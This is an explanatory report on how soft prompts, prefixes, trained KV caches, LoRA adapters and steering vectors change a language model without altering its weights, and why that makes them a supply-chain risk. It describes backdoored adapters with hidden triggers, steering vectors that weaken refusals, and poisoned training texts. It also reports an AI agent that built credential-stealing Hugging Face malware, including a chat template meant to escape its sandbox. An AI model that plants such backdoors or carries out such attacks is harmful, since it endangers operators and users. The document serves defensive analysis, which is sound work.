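# Soft prompts, adapters, KV caches and steering vectors as a software supply-chain risk

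## What are non-weight artifacts, and how do they change a model?

Developers distribute a large language model as a file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. If the developer publishes this file, anyone can download it, confirm that it matches the release and load it. Researchers have found several ways to change the model's behavior without altering the weight file, by loading a second, much smaller file alongside it. The smaller file can make the model answer in Spanish, perform a specialist task or answer questions about a long contract that nobody has pasted in. People share these small files much as programmers share software packages. A harmful one leaves the weight file unchanged, so checking the weight file won't detect it.

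The base model is the published model, whose weight file stays unaltered. A non-weight artifact is a separate file that changes the model's behaviour when loaded. The five main kinds are soft prompts, prefixes, trained KV caches, adapters and steering vectors. Each puts its numbers into the model's computation at a different point.

### The computation inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. In Meta's openly published Llama-3.1-8B, the table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each, according to the configuration that *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces.

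The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on, so the vector at any position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), lightly rearranged, the sum at layer ℓ and position t is

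h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + m(ℓ, t) + Σⱼ aⱼ(ℓ, t)

where m is the output of the MLP and aⱼ is the contribution of the j-th attention head, one of several units that work side by side in the attention block. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An attention head, in the description of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), reads from the residual streams of earlier positions and writes to the current one. For every token it computes two vectors, a key and a value. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, liken the key to an index and the value to the information itself. For the token now being processed the head also computes a query q, and it compares q with each key kⱼ to get a weight:

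aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵣ exp(q·kᵣ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens so far, including the current one. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Another matrix maps this output back into the residual stream. A model "attends" to a token when that token's weight is large.

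A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It fills the cache while the model processes the prompt, then adds one entry per layer and head for each new token.

Non-weight artifacts are possible because an attention head applies the same formula to a key whether the model computed it from the word "contract" or the software read it from a disk, and no later step records where the key came from.

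### Where each kind of artifact acts

A soft prompt, which acts earliest, is a matrix P of trained vectors, each as long as a token embedding. The software places P in front of the embedded text E, so the first layer receives [P; E]. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) set out this form of the technique, in which training adjusts only P and the model stays frozen. A soft prompt can use any vector, while an ordinary prompt is limited to those in the embedding matrix. Because a soft prompt's vectors match no real words, there is no text to read back from the file.

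This extra freedom measurably increases the range of outputs a prompt can produce. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they varied a single free vector in the same place, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token outputs without exhausting the possibilities.

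A few months before the soft-prompt paper, Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had gone deeper into the model. A prefix supplies trained keys and values directly, at every layer, for positions that correspond to no token. If K and V are the tables of keys and values that a head reads, one row per position, a prefix adds rows at the top:

K → [Kᵖ; K] and V → [Vᵖ; V]

In Li and Liang's experiments on GPT-2, prefixes with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model matched full retraining at turning data tables into text. On summarisation, with a different model, prefixes did slightly worse than full retraining. After training, only the prefix needs to be saved. Li and Liang also pointed out that a service can use one unmodified model to handle many users in a single batch, each with their own prefix.

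Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, namely the keys and values that the model computes from it at each layer. Petrov and colleagues say that some prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt, which would make prefixes strictly more powerful. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 382 methods, confirms this in a one-layer, one-token example but leaves the general case unproved.

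A trained KV cache has the same form as a prefix but is usually much longer. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) introduce the alternative name "cartridge" and describe the cache as an array of shape L × p × d × 2, which holds a key and a value, each a vector of width d, for each of p positions in each of L layers. They call the training essentially equivalent to prefix tuning, and they want the cache to stand in for a body of documents. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) also keep all of the model's parameters frozen and put the caches in front of the user's question at run time.

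Servers already keep ordinary KV caches for text that recurs across requests, and Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a trained cache loads through the same mechanism. Anyone with the original text and the base model can verify an ordinary cache by recomputing it and comparing the results, allowing for rounding. This security check does not work for a trained cache, because optimisation produces it and running the model over the documents does not reproduce it.

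Adapters change the matrices that the model multiplies by. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, which the paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Take a weight matrix W₀ that maps an input h to an output. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, write the adapted map as

y = W₀h + (α/r)BAh

The matrix A maps h to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the size of the output. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16 where h has thousands of entries, so A and B together hold far fewer numbers than W₀. The constant α scales the change. An adapter usually attaches such a pair to several matrices in every layer, commonly the query, key and value projections and those inside the MLP.

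A steering vector is the simplest of the five. At a chosen layer the software adds a fixed direction v to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

This α also sets strength, but it is unrelated to the α of LoRA. The usual way to obtain v, which Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, needs no training. A developer collects pairs of texts that differ in one attribute, such as a request with and without the instruction to answer in lowercase. The developer then averages the model's internal vectors separately for each side of the pairs and subtracts one average from the other. The software may add the result at every position or only while the model reads the prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that although the same vector can go into any conversation, its effect on the output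 depends on the state it is added to and on how the later layers process the sum.

The last two kinds are closely related. If r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the adapter adds b multiplied by the number a·h. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of a different family of generative models, concludes that a rank-1 LoRA is a steering vector whose scale depends on the input. A higher-rank adapter adds several such vectors at once.

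### Weights that count as "non-weight"

An adapter's matrices, A and B, are weights by any ordinary definition, since training sets them and the model multiplies by them. Adapters count as non-weight artifacts because they are stored separately from the base model's weights. This can be tested by checking that the hash of the base weight files stays the same when an adapter is added.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same string, and changing even one bit gives an unrelated one. The function is designed so that nobody can construct a different file with the same hash as a given file. A developer can publish the hash of a weight file, and a downloader can recompute it and compare the two. A match shows that the weight file contains the bytes the developer published, but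 the check doesn't cover any other file on the machine.

An adapter normally comes in its own files, separate from the base model. The *PEFT documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, gives an example in which the adapter for a 350-million-parameter model consists of a small configuration file and a 6.3 MB file of numbers. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* states that adapter checkpoints do not include the base model. An operator who hashes the base file before and after loading the adapter therefore gets the same hash both times, even though the model's answers may have changed completely.

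The position is different once somebody merges the adapter. Because the update is linear in h, the two terms collapse into one matrix:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The merged matrix has the same shape as the original and takes no longer to run, which is the main practical reason for merging, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) explains. Thinking Machines, which offers fine-tuning as a service, describes the result in its guide *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* as an ordinary model with no dependency on LoRA. After merging, the update is therefore part of the weights and no longer a non-weight artifact. The merged model's hash differs from the base model's, but so does that of every legitimate fine-tuned model, so the mismatch alone is not evidence of tampering. Someone with the original W₀ can subtract it from W′ to recover the update, up to rounding,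 but the merged file alone is not enough.

At full precision, the merged and separate forms compute the same thing apart from rounding error. Li and colleagues note that if the base model is stored in a compressed low-precision format, the exact merged weights generally will not fit that format, and converting them loses information. Obidov and colleagues argue that merging also dilutes the signals that might reveal a hidden behaviour to a defender, whereas keeping the adapter separate lets a monitor watch the r numbers that A produces from each input (Ah).

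Software can also load the clean base file and the adapter, then merge them in memory. The file on disk keeps its published hash, but the model runs on the merged weights, W′, so checking that hash does not detect the change.

Most of the other artifacts cannot be merged into the model's weights. Li and colleagues show that a generic prefix cannot be merged into the weights of the attention head it acts on, because its effect is not a linear function of the input.

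### What a prefix can and cannot change

That effect has an exact form. Take one head and one query q, and write sⱼ for exp(q·kⱼ/√d) and S for the sum of the sⱼ over the user's tokens. Without a prefix, token j has weight aⱼ = sⱼ/S and the head's output is o. Now add a prefix of one position, with key kₚ, value vₚ and score sₚ = exp(q·kₚ/√d). The numerator for token j stays the same, and the denominator grows from S to S + sₚ. If λ = sₚ/(S + sₚ) is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then

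aⱼ′ = (1 − λ)aⱼ

o′ = λvₚ + (1 − λ)o

All the user's tokens lose attention in the same proportion. Suppose three tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half. They now have 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Petrov and colleagues derive this result and state its consequence: within the layer, a prefix cannot alter which of the user's tokens a head prefers. It can only move the output some way towards vₚ, a vector that is the same whatever the user has written. The input does affect how far the output moves, since λ depends on q. With a longer prefix, vₚ gives way to a weighted average of the prefix's values, so more directions become available. In practice the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined hardly used them, because the split of attention across prefix positions stayed nearly constant from one input to the next. (An equivalent rewriting appears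 earlier, in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), which treats λ as a gate and compares prefixes with adapters.)

Full retraining has no such restriction, because it can change the matrices that produce queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues tested the difference on small models. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix gave 0%. They trained a second model on four tasks in equal proportion, with nothing in the input to indicate which one applied. A one-position prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from roughly 25% to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but its accuracy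 was 1% on a new task that required counting repeated numbers. A rank-1 LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, where a prefix with the same number of parameters got 0%.

So a prefix seems to select and combine what the base model can already do, and to be poor at adding anything new. How far this holds for full-size models is less clear, partly because the restriction applies to a single layer. The next layer receives the shifted outputs as its input. Write tᵢ for the first layer's original output at position i, λᵢ for the prefix's share of attention there, μ for the prefix's constant value vector and H for the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key projections. Leaving out MLPs, residual connections and normalisation, as Petrov and colleagues do, the second layer's score between positions i and j (before the exponential, and up to a constant factor) becomes

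λᵢλⱼ μᵀHμ + λⱼ(1−λᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ + λᵢ(1−λⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1−λᵢ)(1−λⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term matters most here. It raises or lowers the score of token j according to what that token contains, so a token that the second layer used to give little attention can now receive most of it. Unlike retraining, the prefix still cannot change H, the rule by which the layer matches one token against another. But a real model has dozens of layers, each with a non-linear MLP, and a prefix supplies new keys and values at every layer.

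*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the popular version of the claim, that prefixes cannot alter attention. In its experiments on language models, prefixes altered attention significantly, and more so as they got longer relative to the input. The two results are compatible because, as Li and colleagues put it, the ratios stay fixed relative to the same layer without the prefix, and match those of the untouched model only at the lowest layer that has a prefix. Above that layer, the inputs have already changed.

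Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a similar limit by treating a prompt as evidence on which a trained predictor conditions. They conclude that for some target tasks no prompt is good enough and the weights must change. Eyuboglu and colleagues, however, compared trained caches with LoRA adapters of equal memory on real language models, and the caches did better. In one test, a model used a textbook to translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. A cache of about 0.6 GB beat the adapter by 4.5 points on chrF, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Petrov and colleagues had named translation into an unseen language as a task where supplying examples in context would probably fail. The Kalamang test doesn't refute them, because it involves translating out of the unfamiliar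 language, but it suggests that their results on toy problems understate what a long prefix can carry. Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly considered simple toy problems and that the extent of the limits in large models remains open.

This limit still leaves room for attacks, because a capable base model can already write insecure code, praise a product or explain something it would normally refuse to explain. An attacker who wants one of these behaviours does not need to teach the model a new skill. Petrov and colleagues suggest that prefixes may be unable to steer a model towards new harmful behaviour. However, they also take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current safety training masks undesirable skills rather than removing them, and a prefix can select a masked skill.

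### How large the files are

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and 32 attention heads per layer that share 8 sets of keys and values, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family. Each key or value has 128 numbers, so one position needs 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers for its keys and another 1,024 for its values in every layer. At 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes.

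| File | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for one layer | 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8 KB |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 0.16 MB |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 20 × 32 layers × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes | 2.6 MB |
| LoRA, rank 16, on query and value projections | 32 layers × 212,992 × 2 bytes | 13.6 MB |
| Trained KV cache, 2,048 positions | 2,048 × 32 layers × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes | 268 MB |
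| Base model | about 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |

The LoRA figure comes from the query and value projections. The query projection maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096, so its A and B matrices hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. The value projection maps 4,096 to 1,024, so its matrices hold 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. Together they hold 212,992 numbers per layer.

Each position in the KV cache takes up 131,072 bytes. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and an ordinary cache for a text of that length takes up about 17 GB. That is more than the weights, which is why people want a trained substitute of a few hundred megabytes. At the other end of the table, the steering vector is about two million times smaller than the base model and would fit unnoticed in a source-code repository or a settings file. Size is also a poor guide to influence, since Aidakhmetov and colleagues used vectors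 of this length to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in French or Spanish.

### Supply chains, backdoors and triggers

Programmers usually assemble a program from packages that other people wrote, which depend on further packages, and they use tools and download sites that others maintain. Together, these make up the program's software supply chain. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these parts, and the victims install it themselves.

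Event-stream, a small JavaScript package with around two million downloads a week, shows how such an attack works. In 2018 its author, who no longer had much use for it, gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a dependency on a second package, a later version of which contained encrypted code. The code did nothing in almost every program that included it, but inside one Bitcoin wallet application it decrypted itself and tried to steal users' keys. Another programmer noticed only weeks later. A hash check would not have helped, because the registry was serving the exact bytes an authorised publisher had uploaded. Inspecting event-stream's own code would not have revealed the theft either, because the harmful code was in the second package.

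Obidov and colleagues describe the corresponding situation for language models. An operator takes the base model from an established organisation and an adapter from a stranger on a public repository. The attacker fully controls the adapter's training but cannot modify the base model. The adapter file need not contain executable code, because its numerical values cause the harm.

Attackers often plant a backdoor in such a file. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. In the simplest designs, the trigger is a word or phrase in the user's message. Obidov and colleagues list subtler triggers from earlier research, including a topic of conversation, the year stated in the prompt, and a combination of several elements that must all be present. On every other input the model behaves normally, so an operator who tries the adapter on ordinary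 questions sees the advertised behaviour. The wallet theft had the same structure. Its trigger was the description text in the host application's package file, which served as the key that decrypted the code.

An artifact can be harmful without containing a backdoor in this sense. For example, a steering vector that weakens a model's refusals needs no secret word to activate it. It affects every request while it is loaded, and goes unnoticed only until someone makes a request that the model should refuse.

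Researchers usually report the strength of either kind of attack as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested their steering vectors on 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success if at least two of three judging models marked it as a breach. This rate means little without the rate for a clean artifact under the same settings. In one of their eight test cases, the clean vector already had a success rate of 25%.

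## Who shares these files, and what is checked when one is loaded?

Of the five kinds of artifact, only adapters are widely shared in public. People upload them in the thousands to model hubs, which are sites where anyone can publish or download models and related files. Soft prompts, prefixes, steering vectors and trained KV caches are shared far less often, although the software to make and share them is freely available.

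### Large markets and tiny ones

Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, wrote that Hugging Face's hub held more than 3 million models in September 2026. That total doesn't separate adapters from complete models, so the evidence about adapters comes from samples.

On the hub, each language model has a tab listing the adapters made for it. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined the configuration files behind those tabs for four popular models in May 2025. Llama-2-7b had 1,909 shared adapters, 96% of them LoRA. The four models together had 4,543, of which 4,311 were LoRA. The remaining 232 covered all other techniques, including soft prompts and prefixes.

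A newer and larger sample is even more lopsided. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards, the description pages that accompany uploads, that each mentioned exactly one technique of this family. Of these, 20,509 (98.4%) mentioned LoRA. The same post found that LoRA accounted for only 71.3% of the code on GitHub that imports such a technique from Hugging Face's PEFT library, so people seem to try a wider range of techniques than they publish.

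Part of the reason is that much of the software for running models accepts only LoRA adapters. Hugging Face gives the example of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. PEFT can now convert some other adapters to LoRA so that vLLM can load them. In one test on an image model, the converted adapter scored almost the same as the original. But conversion changes the file, so the one an operator serves no longer matches the hash of the one the author published.

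Most activity no longer involves the four models that Liu and colleagues examined. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with about 180 to 210 new repositories a day through the first seven months of the year. Derivatives include compressed copies and fully retrained models as well as adapters, so the number of Qwen adapters shared on the hub can be no higher than this total and is probably much lower.

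In a spring 2026 review of its own hub, Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Someone who chooses an obscure adapter therefore can't rely on earlier users to have noticed a problem. Independent developers also accounted for a larger share of downloads in 2025 (39%) than before 2022 (17%), and many of them adapt and redistribute other people's base models.

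People also share many adapters for image generation. *Beyond LoRA* also sampled 10,000 files from an outside site for image models, and 7,111 of them were LoRA adapters. *Customization under Fire*, a paper on poisoned adapters, names Civitai and Liblib as the places where people trade image adapters. An image adapter typically teaches a model one character, object or drawing style, so a hobbyist may collect dozens. On a smaller scale, people share adapters that give language models a fictional personality for role-playing. Liu and colleagues note that some of this sharing happens in semi-private Discord groups, so counts of public hubs miss it.

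Around 2021 and 2022, hobbyists using KoboldAI, a program for writing fiction with a language model, trained soft prompts on particular genres or authors and shared the files. LoRA adapters later replaced them. Nothing technical prevents people from sharing soft prompts again, since PEFT's *Configuration* reference describes the same save-to-hub functions for soft prompts and prefixes as for adapters. They are slightly less convenient to load than adapters. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the company's main Transformers library can attach LoRA and similar adapters directly, while prompt-based methods need PEFT.

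There is hardly a market for steering vectors, although llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, has been able to load them since 2024 under the name "control vectors". Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe an emerging practice in which users share precomputed vectors together with the pairs of texts used to make them. With the texts, a recipient can recompute the vector in minutes, and many users may prefer to download only the texts.

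Trained KV caches are the newest and rarest of these files. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed them for documents that many requests refer to, so that one person trains the cache once and everyone else loads it. The work is still mostly research. Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon tested caches on sets of documents such as the notes of 20 patients, with one cache per patient. But the developers of PEFT added the method to the library around the beginning of 2026, so anyone who can train an adapter with PEFT can now train a cache too. The most likely early use is inside a single company, on its own documents, where the files may never pass through a public hub.

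### One adapter, from upload to server

The worked example in vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* uses an adapter for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that turns English questions into SQL database queries. The adapter is hosted on Hugging Face under an individual's account, which is a typical way for adapters to reach users.

An adapter's author logs in to Hugging Face and calls a single function, which uploads the trained numbers and a short configuration file. The login shows that the uploader controls the account. Hugging Face also scans uploads for malware and for file formats that can run code when opened. But the usual adapter format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of their layout, and a malware scanner can't detect a backdoor in those numbers. Nobody at Hugging Face checks that the adapter does what its card claims and nothing else.

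A file's presence on the hub does not mean that anyone has approved it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety training removed. In October Hugging Face took down one that its author had labelled as intended for offensive hacking, while similar ones stayed up. A backdoored adapter would be harder for moderators to identify than these openly labelled models, because its description would look innocent.

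The configuration file gives the loading software the adapter's type, its rank, the matrices it attaches to and the base model it belongs to. The base model entry is normally a name, such as "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct", not a hash of the weights. The adapter's author writes this entry, and it can be wrong.

That name can also determine what the user's machine loads. Nous Research's *Peft Fine Tuning* shows two ways to load an adapter. In one, the user loads a base model and then attaches the adapter. In the other, which the guide recommends, the user gives only the adapter's location, and the software reads the configuration file to find the base model and fetches that too. The second way is convenient, but it lets the adapter's author choose the base model. Checking the base model's hash against one obtained from the original developer would reveal that the configuration had pointed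 to an altered copy, but an operator has to run that check deliberately.

An encrypted connection protects the file during download from the hub. The command in vLLM's example gives the repository's name but no version, so it fetches whatever the repository holds at that moment. If the author replaces the adapter on Tuesday, servers set up on Monday and Wednesday will run different files under the same name. Users can prevent this by passing a version identifier to the download function. The command also doesn't check for a digital signature, so the account name is the user's only evidence of who made the adapter.

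To load the file, the software has to match each matrix with a place in the base model, and it rejects an adapter whose dimensions don't fit. vLLM also enforces a maximum rank, mainly to control memory. These checks catch accidental errors, but they don't establish that the author trained the adapter on this base model, because every fine-tuned relative of Llama-3.2-3B has matrices of the same shapes. The operator can optionally give vLLM the name of the adapter's base model, but vLLM uses it mainly to show the adapter's parent in the server's list of models.

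Some models split each layer into many small "expert" networks, and adapters for them come in two layouts. When a server accepts both, vLLM relies on the person loading an adapter to declare its layout and doesn't inspect the file to check. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error and the model produces garbage. Software that doesn't detect a mistake affecting every answer is unlikely to detect a change that affects one answer in a thousand.

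After that, users can request the adapter by name as though it were a separate model. Some adapters are applied without users requesting them. For example, IBM's Granite Speech and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal include adapters that should be active whenever the input contains audio, and vLLM lets an operator apply them automatically. An official release can therefore consist of a base model and an adapter, so hashing only the main weight file checks only part of what the developer shipped.

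The operator may also merge the adapter into the base model. The Nous Research guide shows how to do this in a few lines of code and then upload the result to the hub under a new name. Whoever writes the merged model's card may or may not mention the adapter.

### Servers that accept new adapters while running

A company may have hundreds of adapters for different customers or tasks, and restarting the server to add each one would interrupt every user. vLLM can therefore load an adapter while it runs. A program sends the server a web request containing a name and a file path, and the adapter becomes available at once. Anyone who can reach the address that accepts these requests can change what the server runs. The feature is off by default, and the documentation says not to use it in production "unless it is an isolated, fully trusted environment". An older version of the page explained that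 users might take part in managing the adapters.

vLLM can also load an adapter without a separate loading request. If a user asks for a model name that the server doesn't recognise, a plugin looks for an adapter with that name and loads it. Plugins can search a local folder, cloud storage or an operator-chosen list of Hugging Face repositories. If several plugins are installed, vLLM uses the first match, so the search order can determine which file is loaded. The Hugging Face plugin loads an adapter if the requested folder exists and contains a configuration file. vLLM's developers say that remote downloads are insecure and not intended for production.

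They also provide a way to replace a loaded adapter while keeping its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where training produces a slightly better adapter every few minutes and the server has to load each one. But because the name stays the same, a log entry with the adapter's name doesn't establish which weights produced an answer. An operator who needs to know that later has to record a hash of the adapter at every replacement.

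The warnings may have limited effect, because other products depend on the feature. AIBrix, a system for managing many vLLM servers, has its own adapter-loading function, and the sample configuration in its *Lora Dynamic Loading* marks the vLLM switch as required. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the guide for its Dynamo serving software, lists loading without a restart as a basic function, and Dynamo accepts files from local disks, cloud storage or Hugging Face. This is not reckless if the servers are on a private network, as vLLM's security guide assumes for its unsafe services. But the protection then comes from the network and from control over who may send the loading request, since the server still does not assess the adapter.

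### Apple's controlled channel

Apple took a very different approach when it opened its on-device language model to app developers in 2025. Developers could train LoRA adapters for the model with Apple's toolkit, but each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so they had to train a new one whenever a system update changed the model. They also needed an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a developer account, to release an app that used an adapter, but not to train one or test it locally.

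Apple's system requires users to take less on trust than an open hub does. An adapter cannot run on a base model it was not made for, or specify its own base model. Apple knows which developer is responsible for it. Users never pick an adapter from a stranger's page, because it comes as part of an app, and it affects only that app.

The entitlement and the version rule do less to control what the file contains. The entitlement permits a developer to use adapters, and the version rule establishes that an adapter fits the model. A developer who unknowingly trains on data that somebody else has poisoned can satisfy both requirements. Developers must also retrain for every new model version, which is a considerable burden, and the same rule would be hard to impose in an open ecosystem with thousands of base models and no single owner.

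### Where an attacker could stand

The simplest position for an attacker is as the artifact's author. Liu and colleagues argue that adapters suit an attacker better than complete models do. Few people would download a stranger's language model when well-tested ones from large companies are free, but they will try a stranger's adapter if it makes one of those models better at a task. *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of an adapter for Llama-2-7B as about 10 MB, against 14 GB for the model, so trying one takes little download time or disk space. The attacker can also start from a useful adapter that someone else has shared, as experiments in *LoRATK* show.

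An attacker can also supply the training data instead of the finished file. Aidakhmetov and colleagues study an attack that uses natural-looking but malicious example texts. An honest user who computes a steering vector from these texts gets a harmful vector, and recomputing it gives the same vector because the calculation was correct. An attacker could also tamper with public datasets used to train adapters or outside documents used to train caches.

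An attacker who takes over a trusted account can reach its existing users. The attacker uploads a new version of a popular adapter, and everyone who then downloads it by name without specifying a version receives the new one. In the event-stream case, the volunteer got publishing rights by asking for them. On a hub, a stolen password or access token would also work.

An attacker who breaks into the hub could in principle alter files from many authors at once, or change which file a name points to. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

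Finally, someone inside the operator's own infrastructure with access to the loading address, the storage bucket or the folder of downloaded adapters can substitute a file after every earlier check has passed. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), a demonstration from a company that sells tools against this risk, uses invented pharmaceutical records and gives a model a tool that simulates sending data out of the company. A harmful adapter is much more serious there than in a chatbot that can only produce text.

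Checking the base model's hash detects none of these attacks, because all five attackers can leave the base weights unchanged. They need to change only the artifact or, in some cases, the settings used to load it, such as a steering vector's strength.

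## What real attacks have used files other than the weights?

A downloaded file can run malicious code on the machine that opens it, or it can open safely and then change the model's answers. Malicious code can steal passwords within seconds without a language model, while changed answers do harm only through the people who read them or the programs that act on them. Most of the documented attacks on model hubs ran code. In November 2026, though, a researcher found models on Hugging Face whose uploaders had changed the answers by altering the chat template, a short program that prepares each conversation for the model.

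### Files that run code

For years the usual format for model files was pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One of those instructions makes Python call a named function with given arguments. Legitimate files need it to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs system commands. Python calls the function while loading the file, so a user who loads the file just to inspect it also runs the attacker's commands.

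The safetensors format solves this by leaving out the instructions and storing only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a header that describes their layout. The loader also rejects a file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so nobody can append a program to the end, although the numbers can still hold a backdoor.

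Adapter files in the older pickle format have carried malicious code. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two such files on Hugging Face, named as LoRA weights. When Ali opened them in a controlled environment, they ran system commands, collected environment variables (where servers often keep passwords and access keys) and connected to outside addresses. The danger came from the file format, not from anything the adapter had learned. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download from it when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026. The repository's name suggests that its owner may have been running a test.

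Attackers have disguised other pickle files as complete models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a file that gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had 108 downloads by 30 March 2026, three days after its upload, and Hugging Face removed it following the report. The file's size alone was suspicious, since 10.2 KB is far too small to hold a language model. The Next Web (2026) reported that other attackers had packaged pickle files to evade Hugging Face's scanner, and that Hugging Face was working with the security companies JFrog and Wiz to improve its scanning.

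A repository can also contain Python files, which developers include when the standard libraries don't yet support a model's design. An entry in the configuration file points to the Python file that defines the model. If the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option, the loading software runs that file, so loading the model means running a stranger's code.

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign of this sort, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent built for offensive hacking published a fake Llama model that collected passwords and keys. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was directed by someone JFrog could not identify. It then leaked its own keys to a public repository during a test run. This first model tried three routes: code that the configuration file pointed to, two pickle files, and a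 chat template that tried to escape its sandbox. Recent versions of PyTorch, the library that loads the pickles, block them by default. Hugging Face's Transformers library confines the template to a sandbox, but some servers process templates without one.

Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights. The attack needed only the configuration file and the Python code it pointed to. The model had no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

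An earlier campaign had far more reported downloads. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an official OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an attack that began when a user ran the script and did not involve the weights. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, enough to make the repository the top trending one on the hub, but also reported suspicions that somebody had inflated the figure to make the repository look trustworthy. It listed six further repositories with a similar script. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe and a poor measure of the number of victims.

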